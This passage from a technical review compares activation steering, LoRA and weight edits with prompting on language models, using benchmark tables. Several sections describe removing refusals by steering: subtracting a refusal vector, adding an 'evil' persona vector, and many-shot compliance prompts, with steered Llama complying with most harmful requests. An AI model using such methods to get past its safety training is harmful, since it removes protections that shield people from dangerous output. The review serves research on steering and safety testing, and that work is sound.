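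On the 9B model, varying the dose raised the judge's rating for relevance to the instruction by 0.13 to 0.22 in all four comparisons. Fluency rose slightly each time, and the concept rating moved by less than 0.06 either way. One would expect these changes if the method left more of the answer undisturbed. The gain in relevance had little effect on the overall score because relevance was already the highest of the three ratings. The pattern was less clear on the 2B model, where relevance fell in both one-layer comparisons.

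The best combination, a varying dose at every layer with activation matching, beat prompting on both models. Its lead on the 9B model was 0.045, no more than the variation that Wu and colleagues found between repeated runs. It introduced the concept more strongly than the prompt did (an average rating of 1.20 against 1.06), but its answers were slightly less relevant (1.74 against 1.86). On the 2B model, its lead was larger, but relevance fell further, from 1.76 to 1.43. The method also needs a working prompt to copy, or at least an instruction that produces the activations for training, so it replaces the prompt only when the model runs.

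HyperSteer (Sun et al., 2025) adapts its push to the user's request by a different route. It trains a hypernetwork, a network whose output sets part of another model's computation, to predict an intervention from a written steering instruction and the user's prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte list its AxBench scores as 0.742 on the 2B model and 1.091 on the 9B model, both within 0.02 of prompting. AxBench's own method for predicting a vector from text used only the concept's description, and scored 0.466 at the same layer of the 9B model. HyperSteer's access to the request may explain some of the difference, but the two methods were also trained differently.

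### Trials in which a varying dose did not help

Wu and colleagues had also suspected that pushing on every token harmed fluency and instruction-following, and they tried two fixes while developing RePS. In one, they trained an extra layer to compute each token's steering factor from its activation, much as PSR does. In the other, training chose each token's factor from a short list of values. Both gave "insignificant performance gains" and slowed training and generation.

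They also tried steering only at certain steps, stopping after a fixed number of steps, varying the strength along linear and cosine curves, and using a probe to apply the vector only where the concept was weak. A few changes, such as adding random noise to the steering direction, helped slightly, but they describe the overall gains as negligible. They published no scores for these trials, so it is unclear how small a gain they counted as negligible.

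These trials do not contradict Heyman and Vandeputte's results. With language modelling at one layer of the 9B model, the closest match to what Wu and colleagues describe, a varying dose gained Heyman and Vandeputte only 0.034, and repeated runs can differ by more than that. Their larger gains on AxBench came from copying a prompt's activations and from steering every layer, neither of which Wu and colleagues mention in their account of the trials. Varying the dose would also probably matter less on AxBench, where a response can mention rental services in any sentence and still get full marks for the concept, than on a test where a response fails if its title is in the wrong place.

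### Learning the dose from example responses

Copying a prompt is not the only way to learn a useful dose. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, fixed the steering direction in advance and trained only the dose. They call the method CLAS. At every layer, a learned "sensing vector" c turns each token's activation into a dose for a direction d of length 1:

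h → h + (c · h + b) d

Unlike PSR, CLAS allows a negative dose, which pushes a token away from the concept. The directions came from probes trained to recognise the concept in up to 200 labelled prompts. Hsu and colleagues then trained the sensing vectors by language modelling on only ten example responses per task. They compared CLAS with a fixed dose along the same directions and chose that dose by a search over generated responses.

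The tests used 50 prompts for each of 11 tasks, including step-by-step maths, translation, writing C++ code and shifting the sentiment of a text. The table gives average accuracy as a percentage. DSAS, a method from 2025, uses a probe at each layer that sets what fraction of a fixed steering strength to apply to each input. The last two rows use random directions.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
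|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dose | 51.3 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| DSAS | 49.0 | 67.7 | 75.4 | 76.6 |
| CLAS | 58.9 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| Fixed dose, random direction | 22.9 | 32.0 | 24.7 | 35.6 |
| CLAS, random direction | 46.5 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 65.6 |

DSAS did about as well as a fixed dose, consistent with the failure of Wu and colleagues' probe-based trial. Hsu and colleagues point out that DSAS's probes learn to detect when to steer, not which dose produces the best response, and that DSAS uses one overall strength for every layer, although the typical size of activations differs between layers. The fixed-dose method has the same restriction, so CLAS's lead in this comparison comes partly from setting strengths separately at each layer, not only from varying them between tokens.

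Random directions gave more surprising results. A random direction rarely steered successfully with a fixed dose, but its success rate reached 46 to 72 per cent with a learned one. On Qwen2.5-7B, a random direction with a learned dose even beat a carefully chosen direction with a fixed dose. A learned dose can evidently carry much of the information about a task. The sensing vector has as many numbers as the activation, and multiplying its reading by the direction d gives the same kind of rank-1 change as a small LoRA. CLAS therefore does more than adjust the strength of a steering vector, so its gains can't all count as evidence about uneven dosing.

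The benefit of CLAS depended on the task. Averaged over the four models, it raised accuracy on step-by-step maths from 42 to 76 per cent, and on translation from 43 to 65 per cent. It gained only 1.5 points on shifting sentiment and lost almost 5 on making the vocabulary pompous. This pattern fits Braun and colleagues' view that fixed vectors suit sentiment and style.

Hsu and colleagues also built a test that steering at a fixed strength cannot pass. The model receives a document and has to return a JSON object containing two edited versions of it and an exact copy. In one task, steering should make the first version negative and the second positive, and leave the copy unchanged. A fixed strength has the same sign throughout the response, so it can produce only one of the two sentiments. Many strengths that worked on sentiment alone also broke the JSON format. CLAS did well on both versions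 with all four models, and its copies were typically more than 98 per cent similar to the original.

CLAS's advantage over prompting is mainly in safety tasks. Hsu and colleagues gave the unsteered models a prompt that named the task. When the task was to comply with harmful requests, prompting averaged about 9 per cent and CLAS 80 per cent, because the models' training makes them refuse such requests whatever the prompt says. When the task was to refuse toxic requests, prompting averaged 54 per cent and CLAS 95 per cent. On seven of the other nine tasks, including maths, translation and summarising, prompting averaged 80.1 per cent over the four models and CLAS 79.6 per cent.

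These experiments suggest that being able to vary the dose does little by itself. Wu and colleagues' learned gates and DSAS's probe-based method could both vary it, but they barely improved on a fixed dose. PSR improved most where a response needs steering at particular places, and on Llama-3.1-8B it had to be trained on a prompt's activations. CLAS shows that a useful dose can also be learned from example responses, at least with steering at every layer. On AxBench's larger model, copying the prompt seems to matter more than varying the dose, since at one layer a fixed dose trained to match the prompt's activations did as well as a varying one.

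### Steering over a long conversation

The effects of steering at a fixed strength can also build up over a conversation. For every earlier token, each layer has two lists of numbers, called the key and value, that attention uses when processing later tokens. These are stored in the KV cache so that the whole conversation doesn't have to be recomputed for each new token. If a steering vector has changed the activations of earlier tokens, the keys and values computed from them carry the change into later turns. Each new token is then steered directly and also affected, through attention, by the steered tokens before it.

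*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests steering over 20 turns with the cache kept throughout, on Qwen3-8B and five AxBench concepts. After the first request, the user sends a fixed series of follow-ups that make sense only given the earlier conversation. A judge counts the replies that contain the concept and are reasonably fluent. With contrastive activation addition, this share fell from 36 to 10 per cent as the model got stuck repeating itself. With Linear-AcT, the strongest of the existing steering methods tested, it fell from 52 to 37 per cent. With a system prompt, it fell from 91 to 71 per cent because the replies drifted away from the concept, though they stayed fluent. The paper's own steering method overtook the prompt by turn 20.

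The results are consistent with steered states building up in the cache, especially since the steering methods' settings were chosen on the first turn alone. A steering strength that suits one reply could be too strong once each token also attends to thousands of steered ones. But the text of earlier replies could also affect later ones, since a model that has begun to repeat itself tends to continue even without steering. Keeping the steered text but recomputing its keys and values without the vector would separate the two causes.

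## One direction, several directions or changed weights

A steering vector can only move activations along one line. If a model represents a concept along several directions, no training objective or steering strength would let a single vector do everything a prompt does, and a more flexible method should come closer. Researchers have tested this by raising the rank of the intervention and by changing the weights directly. The extra capacity helped on the smallest model, but a single vector often scored higher on the larger ones.

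### The linear representation hypothesis

Steering with one vector relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that abstract concepts correspond approximately to linear subspaces of the model's activations (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Why Steering Works*). A linear subspace is a line or plane through the origin, or the equivalent in more dimensions. In the two-number example, the line through the origin and (0.6, 0.8) is a linear subspace.

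If a concept lies along a single direction, steering along it should strengthen the concept in proportion to the size of the push, and a second direction should add nothing. But the hypothesis also allows concepts that need several dimensions. For example, "terms related to biochemical compounds" might span a plane, with enzymes along one direction and vitamins along another. A single steering vector could then produce only a fixed mixture of the two.

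Xu and colleagues tested the first prediction by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to an answer with the concept and a matching answer without it. For small steering factors, the logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities grew roughly in proportion to the factor, as the hypothesis predicts. This is fairly weak support, because most smooth systems respond proportionally to a small enough change. LoRA and direct changes to a weight matrix also produced similarly shaped curves. Comparing interventions of different rank on the same concepts is a more useful test of whether one direction is enough.

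### What LoRA, LoReFT and full finetuning can change

LoRA's low-rank correction changes what a weight matrix W does to its input x:

xW → xW + α(xA)B

The matrix A reduces x to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change along r directions.

LoReFT edits the activation h of a prompt token:

h → h + α(hA + b − hR)Rᵀ

The r columns of R are unit vectors at right angles to each other. The product hR gives the activation's current coordinates along those vectors, and hA + b gives the new ones. The formula moves h from the current coordinates toward the new ones, reaching them when α = 1.

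Take r = 1, R = (0.6, 0.8), A = 0 and b = 7.2, the average reading for texts about the bridge. The herb token (2, 1) has a reading of 2.0, so LoReFT moves it by 5.2 along the direction, to (5.12, 5.16). The bridge token (5, 7) has a reading of 8.6, so LoReFT moves it back by 1.4, to (4.16, 5.88). Both tokens end up with a reading of 7.2, whereas adding a fixed vector would have moved both by the same amount.

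Full finetuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where ΔW can have any rank. The table shows how many parameters are trained in each form, per layer or matrix, for 4,096-dimensional activations.

| Form | Change | Varies between tokens | Numbers to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | αw | No | 4,096 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | α(xA)B | Yes | 32,768 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | α(hA + b − hR)Rᵀ | Yes | 32,772 |
| Full finetuning | xΔW | Yes | 16.8 million |

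Comparing these forms never isolates the effect of rank, because LoRA and LoReFT also adapt to each token. In the RePS experiments, Wu and colleagues gave them another advantage by applying them at four layers and the vector at only one.

### More rank helped on the smallest model only

Wu and colleagues trained all three low-rank forms with RePS. The Gemma-2 columns cover AxBench's four sets of 500 concepts, and the Gemma-3 columns cover a set of 100.

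| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

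On the 2B model, LoRA and LoReFT beat prompting on both sets of concepts. At layer 20, the vector trailed prompting by 0.13, while LoReFT beat prompting by 0.07. These results support the claim that more capacity closes the gap.

On the 9B model, the ranking depends on the layer. LoRA and LoReFT act at layers 12, 20, 31 and 39 for both sets of concepts, so their scores hardly change between the two columns. The vector acts only at the layer named in each column. It led LoReFT by 0.14 at layer 20 and trailed it by 0.14 at layer 31, so choosing the right layer mattered as much as having extra directions.

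On the Gemma-3 models, the vector beat LoRA by 0.28 and 0.29, and LoReFT by 0.58 and 0.83. LoReFT's low scores are probably due to a failure of training, because limited capacity cannot explain them. If A equals R in the LoReFT formula, the terms that depend on h cancel and only the constant push αbRᵀ remains, which is a steering vector on the tokens that LoReFT edits. LoReFT can therefore do anything a vector on those tokens can do, and its four layers include the layer at which the vector acted. LoReFT does not edit the response tokens, but Bao and colleagues found on other models that a vector on four prompt tokens steers at least as well as one on every token.

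Wu and colleagues say as much, noting that a more exhaustive search over training settings might better show what LoRA and LoReFT can do. Their search was indeed thin:

- On Gemma-2, it covered only two learning rates, 0.04 and 0.08, for all three forms.
- RePS-trained vectors had guided the choice of the three tuning concepts, which may therefore represent LoRA and LoReFT less well.
- On Gemma-3, the search for the vector covered seven layers, while LoRA and LoReFT had a fixed set of four.
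- On the 27B model, the best setting for LoRA with RePS used a learning rate of 0.001, the lowest on offer, so an even lower one might have worked better.

The 27B score for LoReFT deserves the least weight. Wu and colleagues write that they excluded LoReFT from that benchmark because getting reasonable performance would have taken an impractical number of runs, but their results list a score of 0.436 for it.

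Given this caveat, the results do not show that higher rank makes steering worse. The caveat is weaker support for the claim that more capacity closes the gap with prompting. On the 9B model, LoReFT scored between 0.72 and 0.78 in both AxBench and the later work, with different settings and two objectives, and prompting scored about 0.3 higher each time. More capacity also did not make up for a poor objective, since BiPO scored no higher than 0.22 on Gemma-2 with any of the three forms.

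### Changing weights and changing activations

Changing the weights might close the gap if higher-rank changes to the activations do not. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) worked out how far weight changes and activation changes are equivalent. They studied the feedforward network used in models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. This network multiplies its input h by two matrices, combines the results, and multiplies the combination by a third matrix to get its output.

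A small change Δh to the input affects the output through the first two matrices. A small change ΔW to either of those matrices has the same effect if WΔh equals (ΔW)h. An edit before the network cannot generally reproduce a change to the third matrix, but an edit after the network can. Adila and colleagues recommend editing after the whole layer, where the sum also includes the contribution of attention. Steering vectors usually act there already.

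A constant vector still can't copy a finetuned model exactly, because the change that finetuning makes to a layer's output, (ΔW)h, varies with the activation h. Adila and colleagues therefore trained edits that depend on the activation. These edits came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full finetuning's accuracy, on average across tasks and models, while training 0.04 per cent as many parameters. The tests measured task accuracy, so they don't establish how well such edits introduce concepts.

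Editing activations and finetuning weights can have different effects even when the edit depends on the activation. Suppose a layer's feedforward network adds F to its input x, giving x + F. Finetuning the network's output matrix can rescale F without changing x, giving outputs such as x + 2F. An edit after the layer rescales the sum, giving outputs such as 2x + 2F. Neither can produce 2x + F alone, but together they can, by halving F and then doubling the sum. Adila and colleagues trained both at once, with a constraint that stopped them from learning the same change, and raised accuracy by up to 3.8 per cent over either alone.

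In the closest comparison on concepts, Xu and colleagues trained a full change to one weight matrix, a LoRA and a steering vector with the same objectives on ten AxBench concepts. They used language modelling, RePS and their own objective, SPLIT, which trains on responses with and without the concept and adds a penalty unless the response with the concept is more probable by a set margin. The table gives steering scores out of 2.

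| Form | Gemma-2-9B, language modelling | Gemma-2-9B, RePS | Gemma-2-9B, SPLIT | Qwen2.5-7B, language modelling | Qwen2.5-7B, RePS | Qwen2.5-7B, SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight matrix | 1.45 | 1.64 | 1.62 | 1.13 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| LoRA | 1.52 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| Vector | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.58 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

When each form was trained with its best objective, the three scored within 0.02 of each other on Gemma. On Qwen the vector scored highest under every objective, although the weight matrix has thousands of times as many trainable parameters. The untrained difference-in-means vector scored only 1.06 on Gemma and 1.00 on Qwen, so training the vector mattered much more than adding capacity.

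These scores can't be compared with AxBench's 1.08 for prompting on the 9B model. Xu and colleagues report no score for prompting, and even the unsteered models scored about 0.5 on their test, which suggests the ten concepts were easy to bring up. With so few concepts, differences of 0.1 could be due to chance.

### Arithmetic on weights

Weight steering can also find a vector by subtraction, as difference-in-means does. In *Editing models with task arithmetic*, Ilharco and colleagues finetune a model on a task and subtract the original weights from the finetuned ones to get a "task vector". Adding this vector to the original weights improves the model on the task. Other operations, such as negating the vector or adding several together, change the model's behaviour in different ways.

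The contrastive version uses two finetuned copies of the model, one trained to show a behaviour and one trained to show its opposite. With θ for the original weights, and θ⁺ and θ⁻ for those of the two copies, the steered weights are

θ′ = θ + k(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

The subtraction θ⁺ − θ⁻ cancels whatever both copies learned, such as the length and format of the training examples, and leaves mostly the weight changes that produce the behaviour. The factor k sets the strength, as the steering factor does for a vector. The direction covers every weight that finetuning changed, so its effect on activations can differ across tokens and layers.

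Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, add the weight differences between models trained on contrasting styles to a base model at an adjustable intensity. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering language models with weight arithmetic*, applied the contrastive method to traits such as sycophancy. They report that it often generalised further than activation steering, controlling behaviour on prompts unlike the training data before it damaged general abilities. But sycophancy is a broad trait, so the result doesn't show that weight arithmetic would do better on AxBench's concepts, where the response has to bring in an unrelated topic.

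A steering vector can also be converted into weight changes. *Steer2Edit* (2026) gives each selected weight matrix a rank-1 change that adds the steering direction v to the matrix's output for each token, in proportion to how much of the original output already lay along v. It does not change matrices whose typical output has little alignment with v. The steering strength therefore varies by token instead of being uniform, and the conversion needs no training examples beyond those that produced the vector.

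### One constant vector at every layer

LoRA has two advantages over a steering vector. It acts at many places in the model, and its change depends on the token. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) separated these advantages in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* with a "shift adapter", which trains one vector for each layer and adds that same vector to every token.

The idea came from taking trained LoRAs apart. With μ for the average input to a weight matrix, the change that LoRA makes for an input x splits into a constant part and a part that varies:

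xΔW = μΔW + (x − μ)ΔW

Gröger and colleagues took rank-8 LoRAs trained on 17 tasks and 9 behaviours in 18 models, and replaced the whole change each LoRA makes with the constant part of that change. The constant part alone kept 85 per cent of the improvement on the tasks and 86 per cent on the behaviours. Removing it still left 61 to 84 per cent of the improvement on the tasks, depending on the method. So LoRA often has two ways to reach the same result, and the constant part is sufficient more often than it is necessary.

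They also found that a LoRA moves different inputs in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the constant part on tasks. This is weaker evidence for a single direction than it seems, because a LoRA with random weights reached 0.84 on the same measure. Most of the similarity evidently comes from a large average that the inputs share, and little from training.

Gröger and colleagues trained a shift adapter and a rank-8 LoRA on Gemma-2-2B for each of 500 AxBench concepts. They tested each on held-out instructions, using AxBench's judge and prompts. The table compares both methods with difference-in-means vectors, at AxBench's layer 20 and at every layer.

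| Method | Steering score | Concept | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, layer 20 | 0.180 | 0.18 | 1.92 | 1.19 |
| Difference in means, every layer | 0.207 | 0.26 | 1.73 | 0.79 |
| Shift adapter | 0.867 | 0.97 | 1.49 | 1.12 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.914 | 0.98 | 1.58 | 1.14 |

LoRA had a small but real lead of 0.047 (95 per cent interval 0.021 to 0.072). Most of it came from relevance to the instruction, which fits Heyman and Vandeputte's finding that varying the steering strength leaves more of the answer undisturbed. Training the vectors raised the score by 0.66, about 14 times as much as letting the change depend on the token.

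The test provides little evidence about the gap with prompting. Gröger and colleagues did not score a prompt and stopped responses at 64 tokens, half of AxBench's limit, so their 0.867 can't be compared with AxBench's 0.731 for prompting. They also used the 2B model, where LoRA already did about as well as a prompt.

LoRA's best learning rate was 0.0006, nearly 70 times lower than the lowest rate in Wu and colleagues' search on the same model. The two LoRAs differ in rank, the layers they change and how training sets their strength, so the same rate may not suit both. But a search over only 0.04 and 0.08 could easily have missed LoRA's best settings.

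The experiment by Gröger and colleagues most relevant to prompting may be the one on in-context learning, where the prompt contains worked examples. They split the effect of the examples on the activations in the same way. The constant part kept less of the improvement than LoRA's constant part did, and the two pointed in almost unrelated directions. The effect of examples in a prompt therefore seems to depend more on the input, as Heyman and Vandeputte found for written instructions. A constant vector can reach a similar result without reproducing the prompt's effect on the activations.

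### Which targets one direction can carry

Adding a constant shift to a model's activations can bring out only what the model can already do. Gröger and colleagues showed this with made-up rules that sort lists of invented words into three classes. The shift adapter learned rules based on the first letter or the number of words, with accuracies of 70 to 100 per cent. When the rule used the number of letters or vowels, accuracy stayed at 31 to 40 per cent, which is about chance. A simple classifier could predict the class from the unsteered model's activations only for the rules the shift adapter learned. On the vowel rule, a rank-64 LoRA reached 55 and 52 per cent on two models, compared with 37 and 36 per cent for the shift adapter.

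The same pattern appeared during the training of OLMo-2-7B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a rank-8 LoRA could make the model answer in 40 to 42 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, while a shift adapter could do so in 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter managed 38 to 41. Extra capacity helps most when the model has not yet learned what it is supposed to produce. Missing knowledge is unlikely to be the problem on AxBench, because a fully trained model has already learned about rental services and biochemical compounds and can mention them when prompted.

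Targets can also be hard to produce by steering with one vector even when a prompt can bring them out. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They built each vector by difference in means, from five prompts that encourage the behaviour and five that don't, and added it at layer 15. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly the responses showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

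| Type of target | Vector | Prompted Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The vectors matched prompting on traits but did far worse on identities. Results for style and format were mixed. Steering produced double spacing well but was often worse than prompting at producing capital letters. Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can shift how a model tends to speak but can't supply the knowledge a role requires.

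The near-ties on traits make the vectors look better than they were, because the table leaves out response quality. Averaged over all behaviours, steered responses scored 44.0 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted responses scored about 80 and 88. Under AxBench's harmonic mean, steering would probably have lost to prompting on traits too. It is also unclear which model was prompted, since the text names Llama 3.1 8B and one caption names the much larger Llama 2 70B.

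Missing knowledge is probably not the whole explanation for the weak results on public figures. The model scored 89.1 when the prompt described the persona after the words "You are" and then asked the question. Unless the descriptions held a good deal of biography, the model must have drawn most of the facts from its own weights, and the vector failed to bring them out. One possible reason is that a role such as Marie Curie combines a field of work, a period and a way of speaking, among other things, and the right one to use depends on the question. Attention can pick out what each question needs once the description is in the input, while the vector adds the same mixture every time.

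The other possible reason is that difference in means found poor directions. For a pirate persona, Gröger and colleagues found that the best of several vectors computed without training made the model no more pirate-like, while a trained shift adapter raised its score by 0.29. Part of the failure therefore came from how the direction was found, although the adapter gained 0.89 on bullet points, so a pirate persona is a hard target for constant vectors even with training. Neither team trained a vector for a public figure. Training one and comparing it with a LoRA trained on the same responses would show how much of the 38-point gap on public figures comes from having only one direction.

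## Strong steering, lost coherence and states no prompt produces

In Bas and Novak's tests, steered responses were much less relevant and coherent than prompted ones. Weaker steering would probably have done less damage, but it would also have brought out less of the target behaviour. Any steering method with an adjustable factor faces this trade-off. In AxBench, the instruction-following rating fell steadily as the factor rose, for every method. In some settings the concept rating rose at first and then dropped, so it didn't always make up for the loss. A common explanation is that a strong vector pushes activations into states that never occur when the model processes ordinary text. A theorem from 2026 seems to confirm this, but it has less bearing on coherence than one might expect.

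### Why a moderate dose scores best

The steering score is a harmonic mean, so a single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. Weak steering risks a 0 for the concept, and strong steering risks a 0 for following the instruction or for fluency. The table shows invented ratings for a Golden Gate Bridge vector on two questions, in the order concept, instruction, fluency. The bridge appears in answers about herbs at a low steering factor, but answers about spreadsheet formulas need a higher one.

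| Factor | Herbs: ratings | Herbs: score | Spreadsheet: ratings | Spreadsheet: score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 2 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 0, 2, 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0, 2, 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 2, 0, 1 | 0 | 2, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The average concept rating is highest at factor 5, but there the herb answer no longer mentions herbs, and the average score has dropped to 0.75. The best single factor is 4, where the spreadsheet answer reaches its highest score but the herb answer has already dropped from 1.5 to 1.2. Both answers would score 1.5 if each question had its own factor. AxBench chose one factor per concept, so its vectors were scored at a similar compromise whenever the test questions scored best at different strengths.

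### How an overdosed model fails

When steering is too strong, responses seem to fail in two stages. If it is moderately too strong, the concept takes over the response but the language stays intact, as in the cheerful prose about picnics that replaced an explanation of natural selection. At higher strengths, the language breaks down.

The training objective affects what this breakdown looks like. In samples that Wu and colleagues published with their work on RePS, steering too strongly with vectors trained by language modelling made the model repeat words, while steering too strongly with RePS vectors produced broken text that still resembled sentences. The judge is instructed to give a fluency score of 0 to incomprehensible or repetitive text and 1 to text with noticeable errors, so a RePS vector might keep a score above 0 at a strength where a vector trained by language modelling scores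 0. The handful of samples is too small to show how often this happens.

Strong steering breaks coherence partly because a transformer rescales each activation to a standard size before attention and the feedforward network process it. Suppose an activation has length 100 and the steering vector adds 300 at right angles to it. The sum has length 316, so after rescaling, the original content is only about a third as large as it would have been. The later layers then receive much the same input for every token. They were trained on activations that come from text, not on inputs like these, so the model could plausibly start repeating words.

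### The theorem

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) asked in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* whether any prompt could put a model in the same internal state as steering does. A function is surjective if it reaches every point in its target space. Here the function maps a prompt to the activation it produces at some layer. The space of activations has infinitely many points, but only finitely many prompts exist up to a given length. Prompts therefore reach only isolated points, and Mishra and colleagues call the gaps between them "holes".

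It would still be possible for steering to move an activation from one reachable point exactly onto another. The theorem says that this has probability zero. It assumes the following:

- The model's activation functions are real-analytic, which means that a Taylor series describes them around every point. GELU and tanh qualify.
- The model's weights start from a random draw from a distribution such as a Gaussian, and training runs for a finite number of gradient steps.
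- The steering vector is either random or a difference in means from at least two prompts on each side.
- For a difference in means, the contrasting prompts differ in length, and neither set has a position where every prompt contains the same token.

Chat-formatted prompts violate the last condition as written, because they all begin and end with the same template tokens. The conclusion probably still holds, since the proof only has to rule out a vector that exactly equals the difference between two particular activations.

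The proof starts from two prompts, one steered and one not. With θ for the model's weights, the "collision function" is

g(θ) = ‖natural activation on the unsteered prompt − steered activation on the other prompt‖²

The function g equals zero only if the two activations coincide. Because the model and the difference-in-means vector are both real-analytic in the weights, so is g. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw has probability zero of landing in. For example, a polynomial in one variable has finitely many roots unless it is zero everywhere, so a random number has probability zero of being a root.

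The remaining step is to find one set of weights for which g is not zero, which Mishra and colleagues construct by hand. In one case they set almost everything to zero, so that each activation is just the sum of the token and position embeddings. They then choose embeddings at right angles to each other and show that adding the steering vector to one prompt's activation can't produce the other prompt's activation. The result holds for each pair of prompts, and since there are finitely many pairs, it also holds for all of them at once. For trained models, the argument relies on a 2025 result by Nikolaou and colleagues that training preserves a related property, namely that different prompts almost surely produce different activations.

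A further theorem shows that a vector chosen to make two activations match can do so at one token, but the activations almost surely differ at the next.

### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three small instruction-tuned models with half a billion to about a billion weights. They subtracted the refusal vector on ten requests for harmful content and added a vector for an "evil" persona on ten neutral questions.

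Their main tool was SipIt, Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for recovering a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. SipIt recovered the prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When they forced it to take the nearest token, it mostly rebuilt the original prompt, which produced the unsteered response. This happened even at high steering factors, so the vectors did not move activations towards those of another prompt.

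SipIt only considers prompts of the original length, so the researchers also tried longer ones. They put up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. With 32 or more examples, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. Automatic prompt optimisation also failed to find a prompt that produced the steered activations. When the prompt contained the steered response and an instruction to copy it, Llama reproduced the text word for word, but its activations still did not match.

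No search can cover every prompt, so the experiments can only support the theorem. The copying test also limits how the theorem can be read. According to one of the paper's captions, no real prompt exhibits the steered model's behaviour, but the copying prompt did produce the same words without reproducing the internal state.

### Unreachable is not incoherent

Even if steering takes a model into states that no prompt can produce, that alone does not explain why steered text becomes incoherent. The theorem applies at every strength, so a vector at a millionth of its usual strength would also produce unreachable activations, yet the response would almost certainly be the same as without it. The theorem rules out only exact equality and does not establish how far a steered activation lies from the nearest one that a prompt can produce.

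At a factor of 1, the persona vector made Llama answer a question about career advice in readable prose, telling the user not to waste time on mediocre people. At a factor of 2, Llama and Gemma produced what Mishra and colleagues call garbage, though they used 2 for Qwen, following earlier work. The activations were unreachable in all of these cases, so unreachability can't explain why some of the text was readable and some was garbage.

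Distance from the activations that prompts produce may be a better explanation than unreachability. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which applies a varying dose at every layer, is one of the few to have beaten prompting on AxBench, and it brought activations close to a prompt's. Those steered activations were almost surely unreachable by any prompt too, but they were near reachable ones. Mishra and colleagues leave closeness to natural activations to future work. They also note that the theorem does not cover quantised models, which store numbers at low precision, although a 4-bit version of Llama gave similar results.

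The argument also fails in the other direction, because a prompt can produce a bad state. If a prompt asks for a single word repeated a hundred times, the model's activations will all be states that a prompt produced.

The theorem has firmer implications for safety testing, the paper's main concern. Steering a model into harmful behaviour does not show that a user with access only to the prompt could elicit it. One safety-trained version of Llama-3-8B complied with none of 572 harmful requests, even when its response was forced to begin with "Here", but complied with 91 per cent when steered. Ordinary Llama-3-8B complied with 93 per cent with the forced opening and 99 per cent when steered. Different internal states can therefore produce much the same behaviour.

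### Prompts and vectors as changes in belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues take a contrary view in *Belief dynamics reveal the dual nature of in-context learning and activation steering* (2025). They treat the model as if it held beliefs about which concept is in play. Examples in a prompt add evidence for a concept, while steering changes its prior, the probability the concept has before any evidence. Bayes' rule then combines the two. In the simplest version,

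log-odds of the concept = b + αs + ne

where b is the starting value, α is the steering factor, s is the effect of one unit of steering, n is the number of examples, and e is the evidence from each example.

Suppose the log-odds of a concept appearing start at b = −6, a probability of about 1 in 400, and rise by s = 1.5 for each unit of steering factor and e = 0.5 for each example. Twelve examples raise the log-odds to 0, a probability of 50 per cent. So does a steering factor of 4, or six examples with a factor of 2. With steering alone, the probability rises abruptly, from 18 per cent at a factor of 3 to 82 per cent at a factor of 5. This would help explain why a small change in the factor can make a concept suddenly appear, and why Braun and colleagues got good results from a prompt combined with a weak vector.

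Mishra and colleagues dispute this account. They argue that there may be no series of examples that reproduces steering's internal effects, because steering leads to states with no matching prompt, and they point to the experiment in which more examples moved activations further away. This shows that prompting and steering are different mechanisms, but not that their effects on belief differ. Many internal states could correspond to the same probability that the response will be about the bridge, just as many prompts do. The belief account concerns that probability, so a test of it would measure behaviour, not the distance between activations.

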